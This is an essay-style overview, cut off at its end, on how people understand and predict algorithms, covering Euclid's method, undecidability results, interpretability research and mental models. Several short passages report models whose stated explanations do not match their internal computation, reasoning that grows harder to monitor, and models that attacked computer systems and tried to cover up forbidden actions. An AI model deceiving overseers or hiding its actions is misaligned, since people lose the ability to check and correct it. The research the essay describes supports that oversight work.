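# Understanding Between Humans and Algorithms

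## What is the difference between understanding a machine and coming to an understanding with it?

The study of understanding between people and algorithms draws on philosophy, computer science, linguistics and law. It concerns an everyday situation in which people give instructions to machines, read the output and act on it. Most of these people do not know how the machines work, and often the engineers who built a machine can explain only part of its behaviour.

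Understanding a machine means knowing how it works, as a mechanic understands an engine, whereas coming to an understanding with someone means reaching an agreement, as two neighbours might about a fence. Only the second requires two parties and something for them to agree about, and the neighbours can manage it without knowing how each other's brains work. Now that machines answer in sentences, it is reasonable to ask whether a person can reach an agreement with one, and whether such an agreement could make up for not knowing how the machine works.

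### Algorithms

An algorithm is a finite procedure of exact steps that someone can carry out without insight into why it works. Logicians made the idea precise in the 1930s under the name "effective method". In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* (1997), a method counts as effective when it meets four conditions:

- It consists of a finite number of exact instructions.
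- Anyone who follows it without error reaches the desired result in a finite number of steps.
- A human being could carry it out, at least in principle, with only paper and pencil.
- It demands no insight, intuition or ingenuity from that person.

The fourth condition originally described a job. Before electronic machines, many thousands of people in business, government and research worked as "computers", calculating by rote, and Alan Turing's abstract machine of 1936 was an idealised version of what they did. This was the vague condition, because nobody had spelled out what counts as insight. Turing replaced it with an exact one, that a simple machine can do the calculation by reading and writing symbols according to a fixed table of rules. The claim that such a machine can calculate everything a person can calculate by rote is one version of the Church-Turing thesis. Heinrich Behmann,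 a logician at Göttingen, had described the ambition in a 1921 lecture as "an elimination of thinking in favor of mechanical calculation".

Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers, the largest number that divides both without remainder, is a very old example. In the Clay Mathematics Institute's text of the *Elements*, the instruction is to keep subtracting the smaller number from the larger until what is left divides the number before it. Modern textbooks compress each run of subtractions into one division and keep the remainder. For 252 and 198 the work looks like this:

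- 252 = 1 × 198 + 54
- 198 = 3 × 54 + 36
- 54 = 1 × 36 + 18
- 36 = 2 × 18 + 0

Each line divides the previous divisor by the previous remainder. The last remainder before zero is 18, so the answer is 18.

Suppose an employer gives these instructions, on a sheet with no heading, to a clerk who can divide. She can follow the steps and write down 18, but she will have no idea what 18 is.

A tiler wants the largest square tile that will cover a floor of 252 by 198 centimetres without cutting. The answer is an 18-centimetre tile, with fourteen along one side and eleven along the other. The tiler knows what the steps of the calculation are for, but may leave the arithmetic to a phone and may never have wondered why taking remainders leads to the right tile.

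Knowing why it works takes an argument. Any number that divides both 252 and 198 must also divide their difference, 54. It must then divide 36, which is 198 less three 54s, and then 18, which is 54 less 36. So no common divisor can be larger than 18. Going back up the lines, 18 divides 36, so it also divides 54, 198 and 252, which makes it a common divisor. The remainders shrink at every line, so the procedure has to stop. Euclid's own proof, in Clark University's *Proposition 2*, is by contradiction. If there were a larger common divisor, it would divide each remainder in turn and would eventually have to divide a number smaller than itself.

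The difference between the clerk, the tiler and someone who knows the proof shows up when something goes wrong. If a misprint on the sheet changed the rule to stop as soon as a remainder fell below 20, the rule would still give 18 for 252 and 198. For 100 and 85, it would give 15, when the right answer is 5. The clerk would never notice the mistake, and the tiler would notice only when the tiles did not fit, but someone who knows why the method works could see it on the sheet before anyone bought tiles.

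Operational understanding is knowing how and why a machine's operations produce its outputs. Predictive understanding is being able to tell what the machine will do in new cases, and a person can have some of it without operational understanding. The tiler can say that the phone will show 10 for a floor of 30 by 20, whatever goes on inside the phone.

Some writers instead define understanding by what a person can do. Nesterov and Demina (2021), in *Technology and Understanding*, take up a formula they trace to the seventeenth-century French scholar Marin Mersenne: to understand is to be able to do. Failing to understand is then knowing that one cannot reach the goal. The clerk is hard to fit into this formula because she follows every instruction on the sheet perfectly but has no goal to reach or miss. If her work does not amount to understanding, "doing" has to mean more than executing.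 Philosophers of science who write about "scientific understanding" ask for more. According to Nordmann and Bylieva (2025), in *Hermeneutic Dimensions of Science and Technology*, one test in that research is whether a person can use a theory to foresee how a system will behave without working through the calculation. The clerk fails it. It is a good test of predictive understanding, but a person could pass it from long familiarity and still be unable to give the proof.

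The clerk's position is now common among experts too. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI released a collection of mathematical manuscripts produced by an AI system, with supporting proof files. *Understanding-First AI Engineering* (Zhu, Lu and Ding, 2026) starts from that release and argues that a machine can produce and check a result without anyone understanding more because of it.

### Trained models and agents

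In an ordinary program, a person has written each rule. A programmer building a journey planner might write a rule that any connection under ten minutes is risky. Anyone who can read the code can find that rule, ask why the limit is ten, and change it to twelve.

A model is a program that gets its behaviour from training on data rather than from rules someone wrote line by line. To build one for the same task, engineers would collect records of perhaps a million past connections, each noting whether the passenger caught the second train. They would start with a formula containing many adjustable numbers, called parameters, set to roughly random values. For each record, a training program compares the formula's prediction with what happened and shifts each parameter slightly in the direction that would have improved the prediction. After enough rounds the predictions are good, and the engineers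 freeze the parameters. Whatever the finished model has learned about tight connections is spread across these parameters, and no line in it mentions ten minutes.

The language models behind systems such as ChatGPT are made in the same way, on a far larger scale. Their basic training task is to predict the next piece of a text. Later rounds of training favour answers that follow instructions and that raters judge helpful.

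A trained model still runs an algorithm, which multiplies and adds numbers in a fixed order. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy counts ChatGPT among the programs that implement effective methods. With enough paper and many lifetimes, the clerk could work out its next answer by hand, though she would also need a list of random digits if the software picks words partly by chance. Her sheets would contain no counterpart to Euclid's proof, which gives a reason for every line of his method in terms of common divisors. The only reason training gives for the value of a parameter in the railway model is that moving the number there reduced the error on past records. Opacity usually means that a person does not know, or cannot know, the steps that led a machine to its output. With a trained model, having a complete list of the multiplications would hardly count as knowing those steps.

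A further difference concerns the second of the four conditions, that the method must produce the desired result. Euclid's method provably does. A language model's calculation always ends, so it always produces some text, but there is no proof that the text will be what the user wanted. The same calculation can therefore be an effective method for producing a reply without being an effective method for answering the question.

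An agent is software that pursues a goal over many steps, acting on other systems for the person who started it. Most current agents are built around a language model. The surrounding software gives the model the person's instruction and a list of possible actions, such as searching a timetable or filling in a payment form. It carries out the action named in the model's output, adds the result to the model's input, and runs the model again, until the output marks the task as finished. Delegation means giving a machine a task in this way and letting it choose some or all of the steps.

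Suppose a traveller tells an automated booking agent to get them to Lyon on Friday as cheaply as possible. The agent buys the cheapest ticket that gets them there on Friday, but it is non-refundable and involves three changes of train. The traveller had pictured a direct train, and half expected the meeting in Lyon to move to the following week.

### *Verstehen* and *Verständigung*

German has separate words for the two things that English runs together. *Verstehen* is understanding something. *Verständigung* is coming to an understanding with someone.

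*Verstehen*, or understanding, has a long history as a technical term, but it applies poorly to machines. Nordmann and Bylieva recall that the philosopher Wilhelm Dilthey contrasted it with *Erklären*, explaining, and assigned understanding to art and the humanities and explaining to natural science. By that division, a mechanic can explain an engine but doesn't understand it in Dilthey's sense, and most of what operational understanding covers is also explanation. Thomas Bedorf, a philosopher at Hagen, draws the boundary elsewhere. In his talk abstract for the FernUniversität in Hagen's *Dimensions of Experience in Human-Machine Interaction*, he says that a machine whose processes people know calls for technical knowledge and no hermeneutics (the theory and practice of interpretation), but that when nobody knows the processes, even the programmers can become interpreters. This is a sketch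 more than an argument, but it fits trained models rather well, because their engineers write the training program and then have to find out what they have made by trying things.

In *Truth and Method*, Hans-Georg Gadamer (1975), the leading figure of twentieth-century hermeneutics, holds that to understand is, in the first place, to come to an understanding with each other, always about some subject matter. His translators describe a three-way relation in which one person comes to an understanding with another about something that both thereby understand. Each has to take what the other says seriously as something that may be right, and what goes on in the other's mind is irrelevant. A therapist with a patient, or a detective with a suspect, is interested in the person, so Gadamer does not count either conversation as two people trying to come to an understanding.

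Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist, held that speech as such aims at *Verständigung*, or coming to an understanding. In the essay "What Is Universal Pragmatics?", in *Communication and the Evolution of Society*, he described its goal as agreement, which depends on claims that each speaker must be prepared to justify. He distinguished a minimal sense of understanding, in which two people take an expression in the same way, from a maximal one, in which they also accept that the utterance is right by norms they share. By 1981 he was calling mutual understanding the "inherent telos of human speech", its built-in purpose (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Jürgen Habermas*). He called speaking merely to get one's way with someone strategic action, and he thought it parasitic on speech aimed at mutual understanding.

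Neither philosopher requires the parties to know how each other works. If that is right, ignorance of a machine's inner processes does not by itself prevent people from reaching an understanding with it, since they are just as ignorant of one another's. Any obstacle must be that the machine is not the sort of thing that can take part. *Human-AI Co-Interpretation for Responsible AI* (2026) reports that Pinell, drawing on Gadamer, finds four features of human language use missing in current language models: a grounding in the world, genuine understanding, a community of discourse and a historical tradition. Saying that genuine understanding is missing assumes much of what is in dispute. The claim about grounding is easier to examine, and a booking agent complicates it, because the agent reads live timetables and its output moves money, which gives its words some connection with the world.

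Gadamer called reading a kind of conversation, even though he thought a written text speaks only through the person interpreting it. Someone trying to make sense of a machine's answer may be having a conversation in at least this sense. The comparison would not settle the matter for agents, because an agent, unlike a book, can also take actions such as spending its user's money.

### The ticket to Lyon

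Zhu and colleagues define understanding as a sufficiently accurate and connected grasp of a subject, and what counts as sufficient depends on who needs to understand what, and for what purpose. Whether the traveller understood the agent therefore depends on what the traveller needed. An engineer who has to repair the agent needs operational understanding of it. A traveller who only wants to avoid a bad journey needs to know far less, and some of that is about railways rather than software. Anyone who remembered that cheap tickets often come with strict conditions and slow routes could have guessed roughly what "as cheaply as possible" would lead to, without knowing what a parameter is.

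Zhu and colleagues make a related distinction between understanding a phenomenon and understanding how an AI system produces its outputs. The traveller can understand everything about the ticket and still not know how the software selected it. An explanation from the agent may blur the two kinds of understanding. For example, a note saying that the ticket was forty euros cheaper than the direct train may be true of the fares but a poor guide to the calculation that picked the ticket. The note may also leave the traveller feeling well informed, but Zhu and colleagues warn that finding an explanation clear does not show that one has understood.

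It is a separate question whether the traveller and the agent reached communicative understanding, in which two parties come to an understanding about something through an exchange. "Lyon", "Friday" and "cheaply" had the effect the traveller would have expected, so the exchange looks like a success in Habermas's minimal sense, at least to someone willing to say that software takes an expression in any way at all. It failed in the maximal sense, because the traveller does not accept that this was the right ticket to buy. A clerk at a travel agency would probably have asked about refunds, or assumed that a person who says "as cheaply as possible" has limits. Such assumptions belong to common ground, which is what the parties to an exchange take themselves to share and rely on in what they say next. The traveller relied on limits that never came up in the exchange.

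One could blame this agent for asking too few questions. Suppose a better one had explained that the cheapest ticket had three changes and no refund and that a direct train cost forty euros more, then asked which to buy. The traveller picks the direct train and is happy with it. Some would say that the two have now come to an understanding about the journey. Others would say that the traveller has filled in a longer form, and that only the traveller had a view about what makes a journey good. Getting a better ticket doesn't settle the disagreement, because it is about what a party to an understanding has to be.

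When the actual ticket arrives, the traveller is likely to ask how on earth the machine came up with that. Gadamer thought that when people start to ask this about each other's opinions, they have given up on shared meaning and turned to explaining the other person. Many people approach a machine this way from the start.

The remaining question is whether pressing the button expressed any understanding of what followed. The traveller knew that pressing "go" would lead to a purchase and that they would no longer choose the train, but they did not know which ticket they would get. Ignorance of the result cannot be the whole problem, because the tiler who presses "equals" on a phone does not know the result either. But the tiler knows exactly what kind of answer is coming, and a proof supports it. The traveller knew what task they were handing over but had only a vague idea of the range of things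 that might count as carrying it out.

These questions can have different answers for different people using the same agent. A commuter who has used it every week for a year, and has received a slow, non-refundable ticket each time, knows nothing about how it works but has a very good idea of what will happen after pressing "go". An engineer who helped train the model may know a great deal about how it works and still be as surprised by the three changes as anyone else.

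## How far can people find out how an algorithm works?

An engineer surprised by the three changes of train may want to find out what caused them. Mathematical theorems limit what she could learn about programs by a general method, but they do not show that nobody can guarantee how an AI system will behave, although people sometimes cite them as proof of this.

### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

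No program can tell, for every program and every input, whether the program will eventually stop, a result that goes back to Turing's 1936 paper. Suppose the engineer had written a checker that takes the text of a program and an input and always correctly returns either "stops" or "runs forever". She then writes a second program, Contrary, which takes the text of any program and runs the checker on that program, with the same text as the input. Contrary goes into an endless loop if the checker returns "stops", and stops if the checker returns "runs forever". When she runs Contrary on its own text, it does the opposite of what the checker returns. The checker is therefore wrong in this case, so a checker that is always correct cannot exist.

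In the early 1950s Henry Gordon Rice extended this to any property of a program's behaviour that some programs have and others lack. The *Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (2025) use a very simple property, whether a program adds one to every number it receives. No checker can decide this for all programs, for the following reason:

1. Take any program P and any input w, and suppose someone wants to know whether P stops on w.
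2. Write a new program that takes a number n. It first runs P on w and ignores the result. If that run ever ends, it outputs n + 1.
3. If P stops on w, the new program adds one to every number. If P runs forever, the new program never outputs anything.
4. Give the new program to the supposed checker. "Yes" means that P stops on w, and "no" means that it does not.

The checker would therefore solve the halting problem, which is impossible. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) proves the general case by replacing "n + 1" with any behaviour that has the property being checked. If a program that never outputs anything already has the property, the proof uses a behaviour that lacks it. For example, a program that never outputs anything never orders a non-refundable ticket, so the new program runs P on w and then orders one. A checker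 for "never orders a non-refundable ticket" would again show whether P stops.

In *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2024) use Rice's theorem to show that no procedure can decide, for an arbitrary model, whether its outputs meet a given standard. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (2026) goes further and concludes that guarantees about automated content moderation, code review or the alignment of AI systems "can never be total". That does not follow, because Rice's theorem rules out only a single method that gives the right answer for every program. It allows a proof about one particular program, and such a proof can be a total guarantee, as Euclid's proof about his own method is. It also allows a checker that sometimes returns "don't know".

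Melo and colleagues recommend designing a system to have the desired properties from the start, including always stopping. The booking company could put a short filter between the model and the payment form to reject every non-refundable fare. A proof would then have to cover only the filter, not the model, although it would be of little use if the railway labelled its fares wrongly.

For a language model, the bigger obstacle is the number of possible inputs. The model accepts only a limited length of text and calculates each next piece in a fixed number of operations, so in principle people could settle any question about its outputs by trying every input. But with a vocabulary of 50,000 pieces, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> possible inputs just ten pieces long, which is too many to try.

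### The domino computer

Even a complete record of what a machine did can leave out what someone wants to know. *Beyond World Models* (Gupta and Pruthi, 2026) retells a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter about a computer made of dominoes. Each domino pops back up a fixed time after it falls, so chains of dominoes can carry signals that split, join and run in loops. The network tests whether a number is prime, meaning divisible only by 1 and itself. To test 641, someone lays 641 dominoes end to end in an input stretch and tips the first one. A signal then runs down the "divisor stretch" if the network finds a divisor, or down the "prime stretch" if it finds none.

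Suppose an onlooker asks why a particular domino in the divisor stretch never falls. Someone who has tracked every domino can correctly answer that its neighbours never fall either, and can trace this back through the whole network. The better answer is that 641 is prime. Someone who knows this can also predict, without tracking anything, that the domino will fall for 642. If it fell for 641, she would know that somebody had misplaced a domino, which the other person could not tell from a record of the falls alone.

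Gupta and Pruthi object to the possible reply that "641 is prime" belongs in the record as one more state of the system. They argue that a theory of understanding explains very little if it can count any abstract idea as a state. They compare the case with the mathematician Henri Poincaré's remark that most people who have checked every step of a proof still want to know why the steps come in that order.

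One reason the domino network is easier to understand than a trained model is that it was designed to test for primes, so what it computes can be stated briefly. Nobody designed the arrangement of a trained model's parameters, and there may be no equally short description of what any given part of it computes.

### What makes a machine opaque

Philosophers often start from a definition that Paul Humphreys gave in a 2009 article on computer simulation. A process is epistemically opaque to a person at a certain time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements. It is essentially opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible for them ever to know them all. Both definitions depend heavily on what counts as relevant. The voltage of each transistor in the tiler's phone hardly matters to whether 18 is the right answer. But the person with the full domino record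 still lacks the most important fact.

The information scholar Jenna Burrell, quoted in *Beyond Human* (Fazi, 2020), distinguished three reasons people don't know how an algorithm works: companies and states keep algorithms secret, most people cannot read code, and machine learning works with mathematics on a scale that does not match human reasoning. A regulator with the power to inspect algorithms could deal with the secrecy, and an expert could read the code for people who can't. Neither would help much with the scale, which is the only one of the three problems that also affects a company's own engineers.

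The scale problem is older than machine learning, as an essay in Eurozine on the history of "black boxes" shows. In the 1980s the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum said he did not think anyone could ever properly understand Globus, a simulation of the world economy with about ten thousand lines of code, all written by people. He blamed the size of such systems and their history, because teams put them together over years and most of the original programmers had left by the time anyone used them. This problem fits awkwardly into Burrell's list because it involves neither secrecy nor a lack of skill. In 1960 Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, had worried that people might understand a machine's behaviour only long after they could have done anything about it.

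The same essay quotes Chris Volinsky, whose team worked on film recommendations for the Netflix Prize, saying that there was "no way to comprehend that fully" because the final program combined more than 800 models. The essay then asks what "comprehend" and "fully" mean here. The philosopher Kathleen Creel offered a useful answer in 2020 by separating three kinds of transparency:

- Transparency of the algorithm is knowing which procedure the program as a whole follows.
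- Transparency of the code is knowing how the written program carries out that procedure.
- Transparency of the run is knowing what happened on one occasion, on a particular machine with particular data.

A mathematician may know Euclid's algorithm perfectly and still miss a bug in a program that implements it or a mistyped number in a particular run. With a trained model, by contrast, the engineers can read the code, which is fairly short, and record every number in a run, but they do not know which procedure the parameters carry out.

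### How a model adds 36 and 59

Interpretability research tries to recover the missing procedure. One of the most detailed studies, *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in October 2024. Among other things, it traced how the model adds 36 and 59.

The researchers could not tell how the model reached an answer just by looking at its neurons, the small units that each combine many numbers into one, because a single neuron often seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The companion paper *Circuit Tracing* describes how they trained a replacement for the layers that contain these neurons, with 30 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and people can often label one by looking at the texts that activate it. The researchers then drew a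 graph of which features influenced which others on the way to an answer, and removed the parts that had little effect.

For 36 + 59, the graph contained two parallel routes. Features on the first route respond to rough sizes. One represents adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and it feeds another that represents a sum near 92. On the second route, a feature that responds to adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9 feeds one for a sum ending in 5. The two routes combine to give 95. The rough estimate can be off by almost 5 in either direction, because 95 is the closest number ending in 5 to any estimate between 90 and 100.

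A graph of the replacement model is only a hypothesis about the original model, so the researchers also intervened in the original. The feature for "6 plus 9" was also active in texts that contain no sums, such as a reference to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. Volume 1 came out in 1960, so adding 36 to 1959 gives the year of volume 36, 1995. When the researchers replaced the "6 plus 9" feature with the one for "9 plus 9", the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. This is strong evidence that the feature does what its label suggests, at least in this reference.

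The account can also be tested. If the model's rough estimate for 36 + 59 were off, its answer should be wrong by exactly ten, giving 85 or 105. A pupil who forgets to carry would also write 85, but would be unlikely to write 105. *Increasing Trust in Language Models through the Reuse of Verified Circuits* (2024) describes how Quirke and Barez used this kind of analysis on a tiny model that added five-digit numbers. They found that it failed on rare sums that random testing could easily miss, such as 77778 + 22222, where a carry runs through several digits.

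It is less clear that each model has one correct description. *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, by Kantamneni and Tegmark, found that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a kind of spiral. It proposed that the models add with a "Clock" algorithm, which manipulates the spirals for two numbers to produce the spiral for their sum. These models may add differently from Claude 3.5 Haiku, or the two teams may be describing similar mechanisms in different terms.

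Addition was also one of the successes. Lindsey and colleagues' graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even in those cases the graphs captured only a small fraction of what happened in the model.

### Asking the model

The researchers also asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had arrived at 95. The reply described the method children learn at school, which is to add 6 and 9 to get 15, carry the 1, then add the tens. The graph for this longer exchange showed the same features active as before. According to Lindsey and colleagues, the mismatch arose because the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training texts, but developed its way of adding because it produced correct answers, and nothing in training made the two agree.

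An older system shows the same problem in a simpler form. The Eurozine essay describes software from 2016 that identified birds in photographs and gave reasons. It said, for example, that a bird was a Kentucky warbler because it was yellow with a black cheek patch and a black crown. One program identified the bird, and another received the name and chose a suitable description. The description was true of the warbler but did not explain how the first program had recognised it.

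An October 2025 paper listed in Anthropic's *Transformer Circuits Thread* found evidence that language models can introspect on their internal states, so their reports about themselves may not always be invented. The researchers inserted the pattern of activity for a known concept into a model and asked whether it noticed anything unusual. The best model detected and named the concept about one time in five. This is a better test than asking about sums, because the researchers knew what the right report would be. The result also suggests that users without such a check should give a model's account of itself little weight.

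Many newer models write out their reasoning before they answer, and for a while this text seemed like a convenient way to see how they reach their answers. In December 2026, Lindsey warned in *Interpretability team priorities update* that it may become less useful. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out the reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than that of an earlier model.

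### Interpretability in late 2026

Lindsey also announced that Anthropic's interpretability team had changed its aim. The team had worked mainly towards fully understanding neural networks by breaking them down into parts that people can interpret. It now gives priority to research that could help with safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misbehaviour that a model's text does not reveal and finding its cause. Part of the reason is that someone has to investigate when models attack real computer systems or try to cover up forbidden actions, as they have already done. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and colleagues, explained that Google DeepMind's team had made a similar turn away from "ambitious reverse-engineering" a year earlier.

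Some newer tools are designed to give a readable summary of what a model is processing at a given moment, rather than a full account of how it works. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes a method for turning a model's internal numbers into text. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, present an improved "lens" for reading out concepts partway through a calculation, but caution readers to treat the results like a colleague's early experiments.

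In October 2026, as the big teams were lowering their ambitions, Nick Cammarata of the company Goodfire argued that they had given up on neurons too early. A famous neuron in an early image model responded to both cats and cars, and researchers took this as a sign that networks pack unrelated concepts together. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, Cammarata now thinks the neuron responded to a V shape that cats and cars share. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* estimates, from preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, that roughly 90 per cent of neurons have one main job, if a neuron's positive and negative activity are counted separately, and that only 2 to 4 per cent are not yet understood. In 2023, a project he started at OpenAI had found about 1.7 per cent of neurons interpretable. A companion paper, *Neurons as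 an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), reports that people can describe neurons concisely and predict their activity.

Other researchers were less impressed. *Media Monitor* reports that Chris Potts of Stanford called the essay little more than a hunch, while Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found it interesting but did not think it changed the overall picture much. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center estimated that people understand less than 0.01 per cent of how a leading model works.

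Hilton's figure and Cammarata's can both be roughly right because they measure different things. Knowing a neuron's main job is like knowing that a certain domino falls whenever the input is divisible by 7. That is more useful than a record of which dominoes fell, but it does not yet explain how thousands of dominoes together test whether a number is prime. Cammarata acknowledges that it is still unknown how much combinations of neurons matter.

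### Is complete explanation a vain hope?

Demichelis (2024), in *What Is It That You Don't Understand?*, argues that no amount of progress will bring a complete explanation of such systems, and that the hope of one is "undoubtedly in vain". Part of the argument is that an explanation that left nothing out would just reproduce the model. It would be like the map in a Jorge Luis Borges story that is useless because it is as large as the empire it shows.

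The philosopher Willard Van Orman Quine imagined a linguist who meets speakers of an unknown language. One of them points to a rabbit and says "gavagai". The word might mean the rabbit, its ears, or a rabbit in that particular position, and pointing alone does not show which. Engineers face the same difficulty when they try to find out what a machine's labels refer to. Demichelis gives the example of an image classifier that learned to identify wolves by snow, because every wolf in its training photographs stood in snow.

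Demichelis takes from Ludwig Wittgenstein the point that a rule does not settle its own application. Applying it would require an interpretation, which would be another rule that needs interpreting, and so on without end. People learn words from examples and by using them, and neural networks also learn from examples. A network therefore has no rule by which it calls one picture a cat and another a dog. Demichelis concludes that it makes no sense even to ask why a certain neuron gives a certain result.

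The wolf example does not support such a strong conclusion. In 2016, Marco Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained that classifier badly, using photographs in which every wolf stood in snow, to see whether people would notice. They showed people explanations from LIME, a method that estimates how much each part of a picture contributes to the label, and nearly all of them named the snow as something the classifier might be relying on. Anyone could test that with a photograph of a wolf on grass. Engineers can also change part of a model and see how its output changes, as Lindsey's team did when they changed an output from 1995 to 1998. Quine's linguist cannot do this with a speaker.

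Quine could answer that even complete physical knowledge of a speaker would leave more than one translation possible. Labels on features are a kind of translation, and Lindsey and colleagues call their own short labels "very rough". But if one researcher labels a feature "6 plus 9" and another "6 plus 9, but only in numbers below a thousand", they expect different results for sums with larger numbers, so they can test the labels on those sums. If two labels lead to the same expectations in every possible experiment, choosing between them doesn't matter to someone who wants to predict or repair the machine.

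The argument from Wittgenstein conflates two questions. The first is what makes it correct to call something a cat, and there may well be no rule for that. The second is what caused the software to output "cat" for this picture. The second question has an answer even if the first does not, because the network's multiplications happen whether or not anyone interprets them.

 

Addition may not be typical, though. It has an independent definition, so the researchers knew the right answers and could recognise pieces of arithmetic. Nobody has such a definition of a cat, let alone of a good train journey, and researchers looking for the procedure behind those judgements might find little more than a long list of cases.

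An explanation can be complete without recording every step. Euclid's proof omits almost everything that happens when a phone runs his method, yet it fully explains why the answer is right for every pair of numbers. Nobody knows how much of a trained model's behaviour has an explanation of that kind. Demichelis wrote before the addition study and discusses LIME and a similar method, SHAP, which both weigh parts of the input without tracing what happens inside the model. Demichelis calls interpretation "a makeshift solution" that still has its uses, and insists that people must attempt it where a system might discriminate against someone.

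### Understanding as compression

If every useful explanation leaves things out, it matters which things. *Why We Care About Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) starts from the mathematician Gregory Chaitin's slogan "comprehension is compression". Johannes Kepler compressed two decades of Tycho Brahe's observations into three laws of planetary motion. A stenographer could also have shortened Brahe's records by rewriting them in shorthand, but would have learned nothing about planets.

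Queloz and Beckmann conclude that compression is a by-product of understanding. Understanding a subject means having a mental model of how its parts depend on one another. A person can use this model to make predictions, and they don't need to store what they can predict. For example, Kepler's laws give the position of Mars even on nights when Brahe didn't observe it, which a shorthand for Brahe's observations could not do.

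The addition study fits this description well. A table of all the sums of two numbers from 0 to 99 has 10,000 entries. The two-route account replaces this table with a small table of last digits and a rough estimate, and suggests what kind of mistakes to expect. The account leaves out most of the graph, but a person can remember and use it.

How much an explanation may leave out depends on its purpose. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) traces how a small model predicts "her" in the sentence "The princess lost her crown". Six components are enough to reproduce the prediction. Some carry the information that a princess is female, and others detect the verb "lost" and suggest that a pronoun may follow. When the researchers also required the explanation to hold up against adversarial interference from the parts it left out, they needed a much larger graph, which had 160 components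 for the matching sentence about a prince. The six components would satisfy someone curious about why the model favours "her", but someone who had to guarantee the prediction would need the larger graph. As the five-digit adder shows, a short account can omit the rare case that matters.

An algorithm may have no short explanation. Queloz and Beckmann think that human understanding is compact partly because people have to demonstrate it in conversation and teach it to others. A system trained only to predict accurately doesn't have to do either, so they expect it to tend towards "opaque understanding", which predicts well but is too complex for people to read. Cammarata's findings suggest otherwise, at least for single neurons. If researchers keep looking and find no short explanation, they probably won't be able to prove that none exists. Chaitin showed in the 1970s that any given system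 of mathematical proof has a limit of this kind. Above a certain length, the system cannot prove that a particular piece of data requires an exact description at least that long.

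## Can people predict a machine without knowing how it works?

People predict what most of the machines around them will do without knowing what happens inside. Someone who turns the dial of a refrigerator expects the milk to get colder and is usually right, though few people could describe how a circulating fluid carries heat out of the cabinet. People rely on a mental model, an inner picture of how a system behaves. A useful model lets them predict what the machine will do when they press a button or turn a dial.

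A mental model can leave out most of a machine's mechanism, but it has to link the controls to the results correctly. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Don Norman described his own refrigerator, which had two controls. One set the only thermostat, and the other set a valve that divided the cold air between the freezer and the fresh food compartment. Adjusting one compartment therefore upset the other, but the labels suggested that each had its own thermostat. "One thermostat and one valve" is a very crude description of a refrigerator, but it is good enough for setting the temperatures.

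### Dennett's three stances

The philosopher Daniel Dennett, in *True Believers* (1981), described three strategies for making such predictions, which he called stances.

Someone who takes the physical stance predicts what a thing will do from its physical makeup and the laws of physics. A cook does this when she predicts what will happen to a pot left too long on the burner. The strategy always works in principle, but for anything as complicated as a phone it requires far more detail than a person could handle.

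Someone taking the design stance ignores what a machine is made of and assumes it will work as designed. Almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. These predictions fail when the clock breaks or is in conditions its designers never planned for. Dennett's example is a clock pumped full of liquid helium, whose behavior can be predicted only from physics.

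Someone who takes the intentional stance treats a system as a rational agent, works out which beliefs and desires it ought to have in its position, and expects it to act on them. A chess player, for example, might expect a computer not to take his knight because it would lose a rook by doing so. This strategy seldom identifies a single move, but it may narrow a long list of legal moves to about half a dozen. It fails when the system isn't rational. If a person seems to hold contradictory beliefs, there may be no clear answer to what they believe, and Dennett compares looking for one to drawing the wiring diagram of a partly melted amplifier.

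Dennett also held that anything whose behaviour people can reliably predict in this way really has beliefs, but people can use the strategy without accepting this claim.

The design stance works well for the booking agent's filter that rejects non-refundable fares. It works less well for the trained model, because the engineers know what they trained it for but not exactly what it learned. The intentional stance comes naturally, but the traveller has to decide which desires to assume. Dennett's rule for people is to assume the desires they ought to have, beginning with basic ones such as comfort and the absence of pain, but there is no such list for software. A traveller who assumes only a desire for the lowest fare will predict the three changes of train, while one who adds the usual human desires will wrongly predict a more sensible route.

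### Predicting a ranked feed

Some algorithms are much easier to predict than others, and the difference has little to do with how complicated they are. Popowski, Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this in *People Can Accurately Predict Behavior of Complex Algorithms* (2026), with 1,250 people in the United States and 25 algorithms for ranking social media posts. They preregistered the experiment, publishing their hypothesis and planned analysis in advance.

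Each participant saw a feed of political posts from Twitter/X that one of the algorithms had ranked, but got no information about how it worked. The feed started with 12 posts, six from the top of the ranking and six from the bottom, and participants could add more. After studying it for at least a minute, they answered ten practice questions with feedback and then 30 test questions without. Each question showed two new posts and asked which one the algorithm would rank higher. One post always came from the top eighth of the ranking and the other from the bottom eighth. Someone guessing at random would get about half right.

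The researchers' theory was that people can predict an algorithm if, and only if, it meets three criteria:

- It is available, meaning that the idea behind it comes readily to mind. Extreme toxicity stands out in a political post, so a ranking by toxicity is available. A ranking by the number of first-person pronouns, such as "I" and "we", is not, because hardly anyone would think of counting them.
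- It is compact, meaning that people can treat its behaviour as a single idea. Ranking by most likes is compact. One algorithm in the study favoured either good or bad writing, depending on whether a post had more likes than the median, and was not compact.
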